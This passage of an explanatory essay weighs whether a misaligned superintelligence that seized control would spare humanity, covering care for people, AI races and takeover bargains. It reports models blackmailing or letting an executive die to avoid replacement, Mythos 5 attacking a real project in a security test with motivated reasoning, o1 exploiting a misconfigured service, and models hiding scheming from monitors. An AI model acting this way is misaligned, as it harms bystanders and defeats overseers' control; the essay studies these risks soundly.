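The proportional AI spares people every time. The absolute AI is half a million times more generous than the proportional one when only one galaxy is at stake, but it lets everyone die when 20 billion galaxies are at stake. An AI's kindness when it has little power may therefore be weak evidence of which kind it is.

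Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He isn't assuming a taste for variety. He would call the commenter's example a slight preference, and he agrees that vast stakes could outweigh it. He thinks slight caring is natural because people don't care only about the final arrangement of matter. Even fairly utilitarian people, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens to take their belongings when leaving the aliens alone would mean giving up so little.

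The refusal to kill everyone on Earth is weak evidence for slight proportional care, because it could equally come from a very strong absolute preference or from a rule against killing. The example of the aliens is a better test, since most people have no attachment to them, but nobody has ever had to choose between sparing aliens and gaining a galaxy.

Other commenters doubt that an advanced AI would care in this way. One accepts that proportional care describes some human behaviour, and perhaps minds made of several competing parts, but thinks it a poor description of a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning. Another compares it to scope insensitivity, the human tendency to care little more about a very large quantity than a small one, and expects it to severely impair a superintelligence's general abilities. That objection treats diminishing returns as a mistake, but a person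 who stops eating when full isn't reasoning badly, and an AI that gained little from extra galaxies once it had many could still be excellent at acquiring them.

To show how much an AI would give up by keeping people alive, a third commenter estimates that matter can do at least 10<sup>35</sup> operations per second per kilogram, and that a person needs about 100 times their own weight in supplies and surroundings. Keeping one person alive for one second would then mean forgoing about 10<sup>39</sup> operations, roughly what all the computers now in existence could do in three billion years. This would give an absolute AI that wanted computation a strong reason to let people die. It would make no difference to a proportional AI, because the advance that makes each kilogram so productive would do the same for the rest of the AI's matter.

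### Impatience

Even proportional care can fail if the AI values results less the later they come. The loss of one part in 60 billion from a month's delay counts only the part of the universe that becomes unreachable in that time. If the AI also discounted the future at only 1% a year, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of everything it expected to get. A weight of a billionth would then be about 800,000 times too small to justify the delay. To keep the loss from a month's delay below a billionth, the AI's discount rate would have to be under about one part in 80 million a year.

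Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason a small motivation might not be enough, but he notes that impatient AIs are also less likely to take over. Much of what such an AI wanted might have lost its value by the time it took over, and it would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

An absolute preference for human survival could also persist if the AI discounts future benefits. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of its full value, and most galaxies would take millions or billions of years to reach. The AI would therefore give those galaxies almost no weight, and would mainly compare keeping humans alive with using nearby stars over the next few centuries.

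### Races between AIs

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. When several AIs are competing, a few days' lead can give one of them a much larger share of the total, whereas an AI with no rivals gains almost nothing in the long run by moving a few days faster.

Two AIs might start with industries of equal size that double every month. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters and the other carries on, the second will be twice as large. If they eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size, the first will get a third of it instead of half, losing a third of what it would have had. That is about 20 billion times the share that an AI without rivals would lose through the same delay. Even a two-day pause would reduce its share by about 2%. Almost no slight preference for keeping humans alive would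 be strong enough to justify losses this large.

The loss almost disappears if the AIs can make and keep an agreement. If both pause for the month, each loses only one part in 60 billion. A single AI that cares about people might even be able to get the others to agree by compensating them. If ten AIs had equal shares and only one cared about people, making up the other nine's losses from a month's delay would take about one part in six billion of its resources.

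Commenters under Soares's essay disagree about whether AIs would coordinate this well. One thinks the AIs could agree on how to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another sees no reason AIs would find it easier to reach agreements with each other than with humans. People would do badly if the AIs could cooperate well enough to take over but not well enough to slow down afterwards. That is possible because each AI would gain something from a takeover, while most would gain nothing from slowing down for humanity's sake.

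### Rival claims and forgotten ones

An AI might care about people and about an enormous number of other things just as much. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks these other things could easily outweigh people, because all of them would lose something from a delay. Under proportional care, though, an AI that divided its concern equally among *N* things would give each a weight of 1/*N*, and its concern for people could still justify a month's delay as long as *N* was below about 60 billion.

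The problem is more serious if the other things also need a share of the AI's resources. An AI that gave 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of its resources to each would run out after about 2.2 billion of them. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay imagines a much later AI that refuses to preserve the Earth because every generation of AI between humanity and itself would then want an Earth too. Others replied that humans are special because they started the process, and that an AI can't avoid deciding what happens to people, because they already exist. An AI might not share that view of its own history, but humans would still be unusual among the things it might care about, because they would be there at the start, when it had to choose whether to pause.

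An AI with a small preference for human survival might also never get round to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that have little to do with their main work, even when these would take few resources. Someone with $170 billion could sincerely approve of a project costing a billionth of that, $170, and never think about it again. An AI could give such projects far more attention, and Greenblatt finds this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely. It is a little more worrying because people would need help during the first months of the AI's expansion, before it was rich and had nothing urgent to do.

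The commenter who wrote about peaches gives another way for a slight preference to disappear. An AI might usually pick the option it values most but sometimes pick a lesser one. Such an AI might preserve the Earth 1% of the time if doing so took a single action. If it took five steps, and at each step the AI had a 1% chance of continuing rather than switching to something it liked better, it would finish once in ten billion attempts. This assumes that the AI reconsiders from scratch at every step. An AI that could carry out a takeover would presumably have some ability to stick to a plan, though perhaps mostly to plans for things it cared about a lot.

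### Which kind of care training would produce

One of Yudkowsky's arguments bears directly on the choice between proportional and absolute care. He thinks it is simpler for an AI's goals to cover the whole world than to include extra machinery to limit them in space, time and effort. If training gives an AI a hundred strange drives, he expects that at least one of them could always do a little better with a little more energy, which would be enough to make the AI want all the Sun's light.

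Just one such drive can turn proportional care into something close to an absolute preference. Add a small term to the proportional AI's utility function:

*U* = ln *g* + *ws* + *bg*.

The new drive has constant returns, so the AI now gives up about *c* + *bcR* by sparing people. However small *b* is, the second term exceeds the first once *R* is large enough. With the numbers from the table and a *b* of one millionth per galaxy, the AI spares people as long as it can reach fewer than a million galaxies. If it could reach 20 billion, it would need to give people about 10,000 times as much weight as it does to spare them.

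This depends on the drives adding up to a single score. If an AI instead behaves as though its drives had struck a bargain, with each controlling part of the resources, a drive for unlimited galaxies gets only its own part. The earlier example of a thousand drives sharing an AI's resources equally assumed such a bargain. Nobody knows which description fits a trained AI better, or whether a mind that began as a bargain would stay one. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes sees about a 50% chance that AIs will end up maximising whatever their top motivation is, because a mind trying to become stable might let one motive take over completely.

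Yudkowsky also expects training on hard problems to produce AIs that never settle for less than they can get. His main example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. o1 searched the network, found a misconfigured service that let it control the system running the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command to print the text. He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn, and says that no equally simple version would play as well while conceding a few.

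The o1 example shows persistence, but it can't show whether the model would want ever more, because the task offered nothing further once the model had the text. A commenter on the essay gives examples of game-playing AIs that do ease off. HexHex, which plays the board game Hex, was trained to maximise its chance of winning, and stops trying hard once it is sure to win. The Go program KataGo sometimes passes when it judges that another move would barely change its chances, and researchers have beaten it by exploiting this. Both AIs learned from a score with a maximum. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building AIs whose score has no maximum, such as ones trained to earn as much money as possible, because they are more profitable.

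Developers could also try to produce diminishing returns on purpose. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making rebellion less attractive by training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the paper's example, an AI with constant returns thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over, so humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. An AI with steeply diminishing returns might accept a modest payment. A co-author later said he was unsure whether this training would hold reliably in a superintelligence facing situations very unlike any it had met before.

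If the training did hold, it would make slight care much more likely to be enough, but it wouldn't create any care. An AI with logarithmic utility and a *w* of zero would still give up nothing for people. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against imagining that a partly successful alignment effort would leave an AI with the full set of human values at a low weight, and that these values would guide its actions once its other wants were satisfied.

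*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some unintended motives might take very little to satisfy. If an AI wanted a high score on each task, for example, developers could easily give it one. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't keep people safe from an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, which would still be at high risk of taking control. But the essay proposes experiments that could help show the shape of an AI's preferences. Developers would offer an AI a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble on a real task, repeat this across many kinds of task, and keep their promises.

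A single choice between gambles may not show whether an AI has logarithmic utility or constant returns. An AI with logarithmic utility takes the certain $40 if it starts with less than $80, but if it starts with more, it takes the gamble, just as an AI with constant returns would. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the AI counts as its own resources and then change that amount by a large factor. For instance, they could give a model a project budget, let it spend part of the money to protect bystanders, and then repeat the test with a budget a thousand times larger. The most the model would pay should also rise a thousandfold if its care is proportional, but stay the same if its preference is absolute.

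In the first attempt at such an experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was told the procedure and offered donations on its behalf. It generally denied having preferences of its own. It chose reluctantly in one of two trials and refused both options in the other. Even if a model did answer, its choices would be about dollars, and they would have to hold across a jump from one star to about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars to show whether it would spare the Earth.

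## What today's AI systems show about care for human life

No AI has yet had the power to decide whether humanity survives. But language models readily answer questions about what human lives are worth, and in 2026 some acted against real people during security tests. Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence would apply to a superintelligence.

Optimists usually start by pointing out that a language model already has concepts such as kindness, murder and promises when developers begin to reward it, so training can build motives out of them. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could use in this way. In the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues describe, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training picks out one of them, the assistant, and refines it. Since the characters come from human writing, the assistant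 should have broadly human motives, including some concern for human life.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts this picture for the sake of argument and still expects it to fail. The training data contains no examples of artificial superintelligence (ASI), so when reinforcement learning makes a model superintelligent, the model will have to extrapolate how a superintelligent version of its character would behave. The result may not be what humanity would want on reflection.

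That is a good reason to doubt that such an AI would share our considered ideals, but a weaker reason to expect it to kill everyone, because almost any extrapolation of a decent character would rule that out. But human writing contains many stories about machines that turn on people, and a model has learned those characters too.

### Whether models have learned what is good

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the AI safety researcher known as davidad makes the much stronger claim that at some point between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped a natural abstraction of good. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different kinds of mind would arrive at because it reflects something real, not just the habits of one species.

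Until about 2012, davidad believed that a mind superhuman in every area would also be superhuman at morality. He later concluded from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games better than any human, that strategic skill could come without moral skill. He still thinks this is possible in principle. But he now believes the most efficient way for an AI to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts and then correct them by finding more coherent explanations. Goodness would be one of those concepts, which would make alignment much easier than he had thought.

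The other speaker thinks no human or AI has discovered such an abstraction. This sceptic thinks human morality works fairly well in familiar situations but fails badly outside them, and that anyone who had really discovered goodness should be able to say which constitutions would be better, or what someone with unilateral power over everyone else ought to do. The sceptic finds that models give contradictory answers to such questions depending on the prompt, and that models regularly lie.

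Davidad agrees that models often deceive their users. He compares them to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in a calculus exam. Such a student makes different mistakes from one who doesn't understand it, and is much more likely to improve with practice. But he wouldn't rely on this understanding in a very powerful AI. Asked about agents that could talk almost anyone into almost anything within five minutes, he put the chance that they could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else at 20–60%, and said he would want their morality to become more robust to match.

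The two also disagree about how to judge a model's grasp of goodness. Davidad thinks question-and-answer tests can't measure it at all, but that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. He regained his own confidence over the previous year by talking to models about it. The sceptic replies that models amplify parts of a person's thinking that have little connection to reality.

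Davidad says that models adapt to the people they talk to, and do so faster than people adapt to them. This makes his conversations with them rather weak evidence, because a model talking to someone who believes in a natural abstraction of good may well seem to believe in it too. However, an AI could let people live without understanding all of morality. A model could be confused about abortion and embryo selection, two of the subjects the speakers discuss, and still be clear that it shouldn't kill everyone. Human survival depends more on whether a model acts on the moral concepts it has when it is working on another task.

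### What models say lives are worth

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, measured the values that models express. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome so as to match the answers. In their statistical model, outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*<sub>*x*</sub> and a spread *σ*<sub>*x*</sub>, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

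Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference between the averages equals the combined spread, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The answers of larger models fitted such a scheme better than those of smaller ones.

Some of the outcomes involved saving different numbers of people from different countries. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's preferences among these outcomes to calculate that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain people.

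These are disturbing preferences, but they aren't indifferent ones, since the model preferred to save more people rather than fewer. The ratio of ten to one also depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving *N* people from a given group is

*U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A ten-to-one exchange rate requires a difference in *b* of 2.3 when *a* is 1, but only 0.23 when *a* is 0.1. So if a model's answers barely change with the number of people saved, a slight preference for one country can look like a very unequal valuation of lives. A logarithmic curve also implies, oddly, that the difference between seven and eight billion survivors matters less than the difference between one and two.

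A model gives up nothing by saying it would rather save more people, so even perfectly consistent answers don't show what it would do if saving someone got in the way of a task.

### A life against a goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email at a fictional company and discovered that an executive planned to replace it. In one scenario, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die unless an automatic alert brought help. The model could cancel the alert, but its instructions allowed this only for false alarms. Most of the models were willing to cancel it and let him die.

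Anthropic called this scenario extremely contrived. The researchers had given the models a goal that the executive threatened and few other ways to protect it. Many of the models may also have suspected that nobody was in danger. In a related scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was being tested. Suspicion seems to have made the model behave better, so a low rate of harm in a test could underestimate the rate outside it.

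The experiment shows that a model can understand that someone will die and still choose an action that causes the death. It doesn't show that the model gave his life no weight. The model had to choose between letting him live and protecting its goal, whereas a very powerful AI might have to give up only a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. A model with a slight preference for human survival could let the man die to protect its goal, yet still give up that tiny share of resources to keep people alive.

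Further training can also replace a model's concern for people with open hostility. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, the rate of misaligned answers reached 50% for some models.

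The same insecure code produced no such change when the requests in the training examples explained that it was for a security class. Without that explanation, the model had apparently learned about the kind of character who would secretly sabotage a user's work. This suggests that a model's good conduct can be fragile, but it also fits the idea that human writing shapes the conduct that replaces it. The damaged model's responses sounded like a villain's and showed a strong interest in people, which is far from the indifference we would expect if its goals were drawn at random. Hostility would be no safer for us than indifference if the model acted on it.

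### When the target was real

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The project's owner had no connection to the exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gives models internet access and disables some safety filters in such tests to find out what the models can do. Nobody suffered real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

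Mythos 5's written reasoning was inconsistent about harm. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that during the run, the model first ruled out one approach because it would cause real-world harm. It then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation, eventually concluded that the consequences were real, and carried on.

The model may simply have made an honest mistake about what was real. Such a mistake would be understandable in four other incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, because Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have changed what Mythos 5 did at AISI.

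Models on long tasks rely on summaries of their earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with software faking the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

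With about four insertions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task instead of answering questions, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 insertions. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

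Mythos 5 therefore responded much more to an order than to the knowledge that it would hurt someone. This matters for incidental care because an AI that had taken over would have nobody to give it orders. If its concern for people consisted mainly of obeying rules about them, that concern might disappear once nobody was giving it rules.

Five of the six other models in this part of the study also attacked in some cases where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models. Anthropic also replayed the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript,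 compared with 0–13% for three other models, so not all language models behave as Mythos 5 did.

### How the models justified it

Of the runs in which a model attacked, 11% to 57% contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people, depending on the model. So in many runs, the model may not have weighed harm against finishing the task at all. If a model cares about people but doesn't consider them when it acts, its concern doesn't protect them.

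When Mythos 5 did discuss the maintainer, it often gave bad reasons for claiming that he or she was simulated. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model, including less capable ones from the same company.

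The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive is probably to complete the task, although they had no access to the details of the model's training. Their explanation fits the finding by Højmark and colleagues that o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. It also suggests that slight care for people could fail without being outweighed by other goals. An AI might sincerely believe that people matter but persuade itself that the ones in its way aren't real people, or that a stored copy would be just as good.

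To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and read their reasoning when they held back:

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
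| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever carried out the attack, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, and an AI with all the power in the world would have far fewer of those. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that could still apply if the attack were easy.

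Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked so often partly because it thought nobody would get hurt.

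The researchers studied only cybersecurity exercises, which might bring out unusually ruthless behaviour because their purpose is to attack things. But in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents. None of these experiments put a life at stake, however, and a model that will damage someone's software might still refuse to kill a person.

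### Byrnes's case for setting this evidence aside

Steven Byrnes, who defended a version of the counting argument against Belrose and Pope, thinks the behavior of present models, good or bad, is weak evidence about superintelligence. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that without new techniques a superintelligence would be callously indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. An imaginary optimist objects that humans and language models are the only minds we have ever seen, and almost none of them are that callous. Byrnes answers that he is worried about a system very different from today's language models, one that learns by reinforcement and plans with a model of the world, as he thinks the human brain does.

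He argues that an AI able to run innovative companies for years, or to invent new sciences, would be achieving things that random actions almost never would. He thinks that in practice only two things could explain how the AI finds the right actions. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. The other is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does the same.

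Consequentialist search tends to make an AI pursue its goals ruthlessly. An AI that thinks it is good for people to be happy will look for whatever is most likely to make them happy, which might be drugging them by force. An AI that seems to have learned not to lie may have learned only not to get caught. Imitation doesn't have this effect, because most of the people an AI imitates aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks today's language models are fairly nice because they owe almost all their abilities to imitation.

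He doesn't expect this to last. He thinks language models will never get far beyond human knowledge if they remain imitators, and developers will eventually build superintelligence another way. If someone does take language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks it will be by making them consequentialists. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on his doubts about how far language models can go.

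In the comments, Byrnes explains this with a thought experiment. Humans in 30,000 BC had no outside source of training data, yet their descendants invented science and industry. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and hoping for similar progress. The models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, so they would need some way to decide which ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. Byrnes argues that any workable way of deciding amounts to an objective. As the models kept learning from that objective, what they had learned from human writing would become a smaller and smaller part of their training.

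Dilution alone might not remove a slight concern for people, though. If the new training were 99 times as large as the original, human writing would still make up 1% of the total. To reduce that share to a billionth, the new training would have to be about a billion times as large as the original. A share of the training data is not the same as a share of an AI's goals, but the comparison shows that Byrnes's argument needs more than dilution, because it also requires the objective to select against concern for people. Even a small disadvantage would then add up over many rounds.

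### Objections to Byrnes

One commenter thinks it more than 50% likely that developers could keep an AI's good character intact by continuing to train it as it learns. The AI would also interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, as people do, and could check its own conduct against them. This would keep the share of human-derived training from falling towards zero. Byrnes complains that people who expect models to learn in this open-ended way seldom explain how it would work, and suspects that the ruthless objective is hidden in the part they leave out.

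Another asks why an AI couldn't imitate the way humans invent things, social instincts included. Byrnes replies that a model that had watched 1,000 people learn category theory, a branch of mathematics, would pick up the subject and all the usual misconceptions about it. He doesn't think it would pick up the general process of learning well enough to invent a new field.

A third commenter doubts that even reinforcement learning would favor ruthlessness. Someone who pretends to care about friends and exploits them whenever possible will probably end up with fewer close friends, because people are good at reading one another. Developers can read an AI much better, since they can see everything it does, look inside it and test it in alternative situations. The commenter also expects equally capable AIs to help judge its conduct.

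Byrnes answers that if helping people is a good strategy, a ruthless AI that cares only about its objective will notice this and help for as long as the strategy works. He therefore thinks selection would at best be neutral between real and pretended care, and would more likely favour pretence. If developers corrected the AI whenever a tool detected scheming, they might just teach it to hide its thoughts.

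His argument shows that an AI can perform well without kindness, but not that kindness would hurt its performance. If selection were neutral, care that a model had picked up from human writing could survive. The case for indifference then depends on how often caring about people would lower an AI's score, which is also what divides Christiano from the pessimists.

Several commenters point out that humans are consequentialists too, and have built a civilisation without being ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. Programmers could in principle do something similar for AIs. He is working on this and thinks a solution probably exists, but says nobody has found it yet.

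The most serious worry about a theory that sets aside all current evidence is that nothing could count against it. An older essay, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, has this problem to some degree, because it treats the absence of dangerous traits in language models as a sign that they aren't capable of becoming AGI. Byrnes, by contrast, says he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pre-training, used only reinforcement learning from a random starting point, and got a capable AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably also be confused if a model still wasn't ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning no longer resembled any language.

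### Sympathy for both sides

In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), Byrnes argued that the two camps are each largely right, but about different systems. He thinks there are good reasons to expect superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough. He also thinks there are good reasons to think that existing alignment techniques are adequate for current language models and may well remain so.

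He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares put too much weight on the misbehaviour of present models, which are nice and obedient in some situations and mean, defiant or just weird in others. One can infer from this that future models might be badly misaligned, but not that they definitely will be. He also thinks researchers who work on language models don't take enough account of what would happen after much more reinforcement learning.

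A commenter defends Yudkowsky and Soares by arguing that current models are safe only because they aren't superintelligent. The commenter thinks developers could get a confined mind of ordinary human ability to behave acceptably within six months by trial and error, if they could train it however they liked. Trying the same method on a superintelligence would, in the commenter's view, kill everyone, because nobody would survive the first serious error to correct it.

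Another commenter suggests that Christiano's case for slight kindness doesn't depend on language models, since it relies on the messiness of training in general. Byrnes replies that kindness depends on how an AI chooses its actions. He expects some from AIs that imitate people, but none from AIs that rely on reinforcement learning or planning, unless their designers give them an unusual kind of objective.

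Today's models have learned in both ways, and Mythos 5 behaved roughly as Byrnes's account suggests. It answered questions as a considerate person would, but acted as if those answers didn't matter when it had a hard task to finish. Järviniemi and colleagues think alignment training may carry over better to questions than to long tasks, but they couldn't test this. Opus 5.5 is newer and never attacked, which is some evidence against the pessimistic reading, though it may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

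### Judging an AI that has nothing to fear

A model's statements about human life are good evidence of what it understands. These statements rule out the idea that a capable AI would kill people because it had no concept of a person or didn't know that people want to live. They are much weaker evidence of what a model would do, since Mythos 5 correctly described the harm it went on to attempt.

Tests of behavior are more informative, but UK AISI considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than whether it can. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to pass, or behave badly because it thinks nobody will get hurt. We would also expect good behavior from an AI that was indifferent to people but still depended on them, such as Bostrom's hypothetical AI whose only goal is to calculate pi.

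Failures are easier to interpret, but in most tests so far, models could spare people only by giving up their whole task or accepting their own replacement. To detect slight care, researchers could give a model two ways to finish the same task, one of which is slightly quicker but hurts a bystander, and then reduce the time saved until the model chooses the harmless way. A model that still hurt the bystander to save a millionth of its time would be close to indifferent in practice.

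Real incidents avoid the worry that the model was only playing along with an exercise, at least when it believes its surroundings are real. But humans can still shut the model down in these incidents, and it has usually failed at something and is looking for a way around an obstacle. Such incidents can show that a model will harm people when they are useful to it, but not whether it would protect people who were merely in the way of its expansion, because no model has been in that position.

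A model's reasons for holding back may be more revealing than how often it does so. Fear of getting caught and practical obstacles would no longer restrain it after a takeover. Respect for the limits of a task might not either, because no human would be setting the tasks. Concern about the harm itself could remain and still protect people. Järviniemi and colleagues counted "out of scope" and "harmful" as a single category, so their results don't show how many of the models that held back did so out of concern about harm.

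## Other reasons to spare humans, and estimates of how many would die

An AI that did not care about people could still keep them alive if it expected to gain from it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this motive is more likely to save people than kindness. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism came from each, he guessed 60% from this kind of trade and 40% from kindness.

Humans themselves would have little to trade with. Someone who had an AI locked in a box could offer to release it in return for half the universe, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of their book's online resources, that a superintelligence is unlikely to have anything like human honour and that nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Soares has also argued that the AI would have a reason to keep its promise only if its release depended on whether it would keep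 it. People who can't read its mind in detail would release an honest AI and a lying one on the same evidence, and the lying one would end up with twice as much. He suspects that anyone who could tell the two apart could build a friendly AI instead.

### Payment from aliens

An AI that spread through space might meet other civilisations, and some of them might reward it for having kept its creators alive. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states to sell to aliens, but he says this isn't what most people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone.

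Even a small chance of finding buyers who would pay little could give an AI reason to spare humans. Suppose the AI sees a one in 1,000 chance of meeting aliens who would pay the equivalent of a millionth of its resources for living humans. The expected payment is a billionth of its resources, about 60 times what it would lose by delaying its expansion for a month.

But the AI would have to guess what the buyers wanted. Raymond Arnold, who discussed the question with Greenblatt at length, thinks stored copies would appeal to the widest range of buyers. An AI with the copies could rebuild the solar system later if a buyer asked, so it would lose only the buyers who insisted that human life continue without a break. Other aliens might want humans for a zoo, or prefer a perfectly preserved copy to a civilisation that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Arnold compares this to the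 problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case God rewards believers. The wager has this problem because there could be many gods who want different things.

Greenblatt replies that it would be rather surprising if the aliens who bid highest wanted to do something to people that those people would consider as bad as death. That seems right about aliens who care what humans want, but not about those who are only curious about us. A reader of the notes on Redwood Research's site adds that even kind aliens might not help, because they would have to regret the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

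### Bargains with people who can't be reached

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who can't communicate or affect each other. Each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi describes such a trade between misaligned AIs and humans who solved alignment. According to one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches. If humans solve alignment in some branches, they could spend part of their resources on whatever misaligned AIs want, on condition that such AIs spare people in the branches where alignment failed.

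Whether they could afford this depends on how common the successful branches are. Suppose they make up a share *p* of the total, and that sparing people costs an AI a share *c* of its resources. If resources are worth the same to the AI in every branch, the survivors have to give up at least

*c*(1 − *p*) / *p*

of what they have. If *c* is one part in 60 billion, for a month's delay, and *p* is 1%, that is about one part in 600 million. If *p* is one in 10 billion, it is about a sixth of everything. If *p* is far smaller still, they can't pay at all.

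Soares suspects that *p* is tiny. Someone can be 20% confident that humanity will succeed without thinking that 20% of branches do, because the facts that decide the outcome may be the same in nearly all of them. He calculates that if success would take 75 lucky coin tosses from where we are now, everything the survivors owned couldn't buy even one star for each failed branch. Branches that split off long ago may include more successes, but their inhabitants would have many other lost populations to save and less reason to care about ours.

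Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that Soares's career suggests a larger *p*. A little quantum randomness before his birth could have produced a different person. If his work lowers the risk of a takeover by even one part in 10 billion, a few chance events can change the outcome in at least about that share of branches. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough to save humanity if they came 50 years earlier, but doubted they would be enough now. Greenblatt admitted that a *p* of one in 10 billion would make trade difficult, which follows from the formula.

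Soares also expects competition. An AI in another branch might offer to turn two planets into paperclips if this one turns a planet into staples, and the survivors would have to beat that offer. They might also not want to bid. Matolcsi promises to contribute resources if he lives to see a good future, but a commenter compares this to a child who vows to spend his adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi thinks the child might well keep the promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter doubts that this applies to people who could always do more good with more resources.

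Christiano finds such bargains easier to believe in because they would take so few resources. He thinks almost any argument for cooperating with distant civilisations could justify spending a billionth of one's resources, and that Soares and Yudkowsky have never given a plausible argument against this. Soares says one argument for such cooperation, that agents who reason alike should cooperate even without contact, has seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely.

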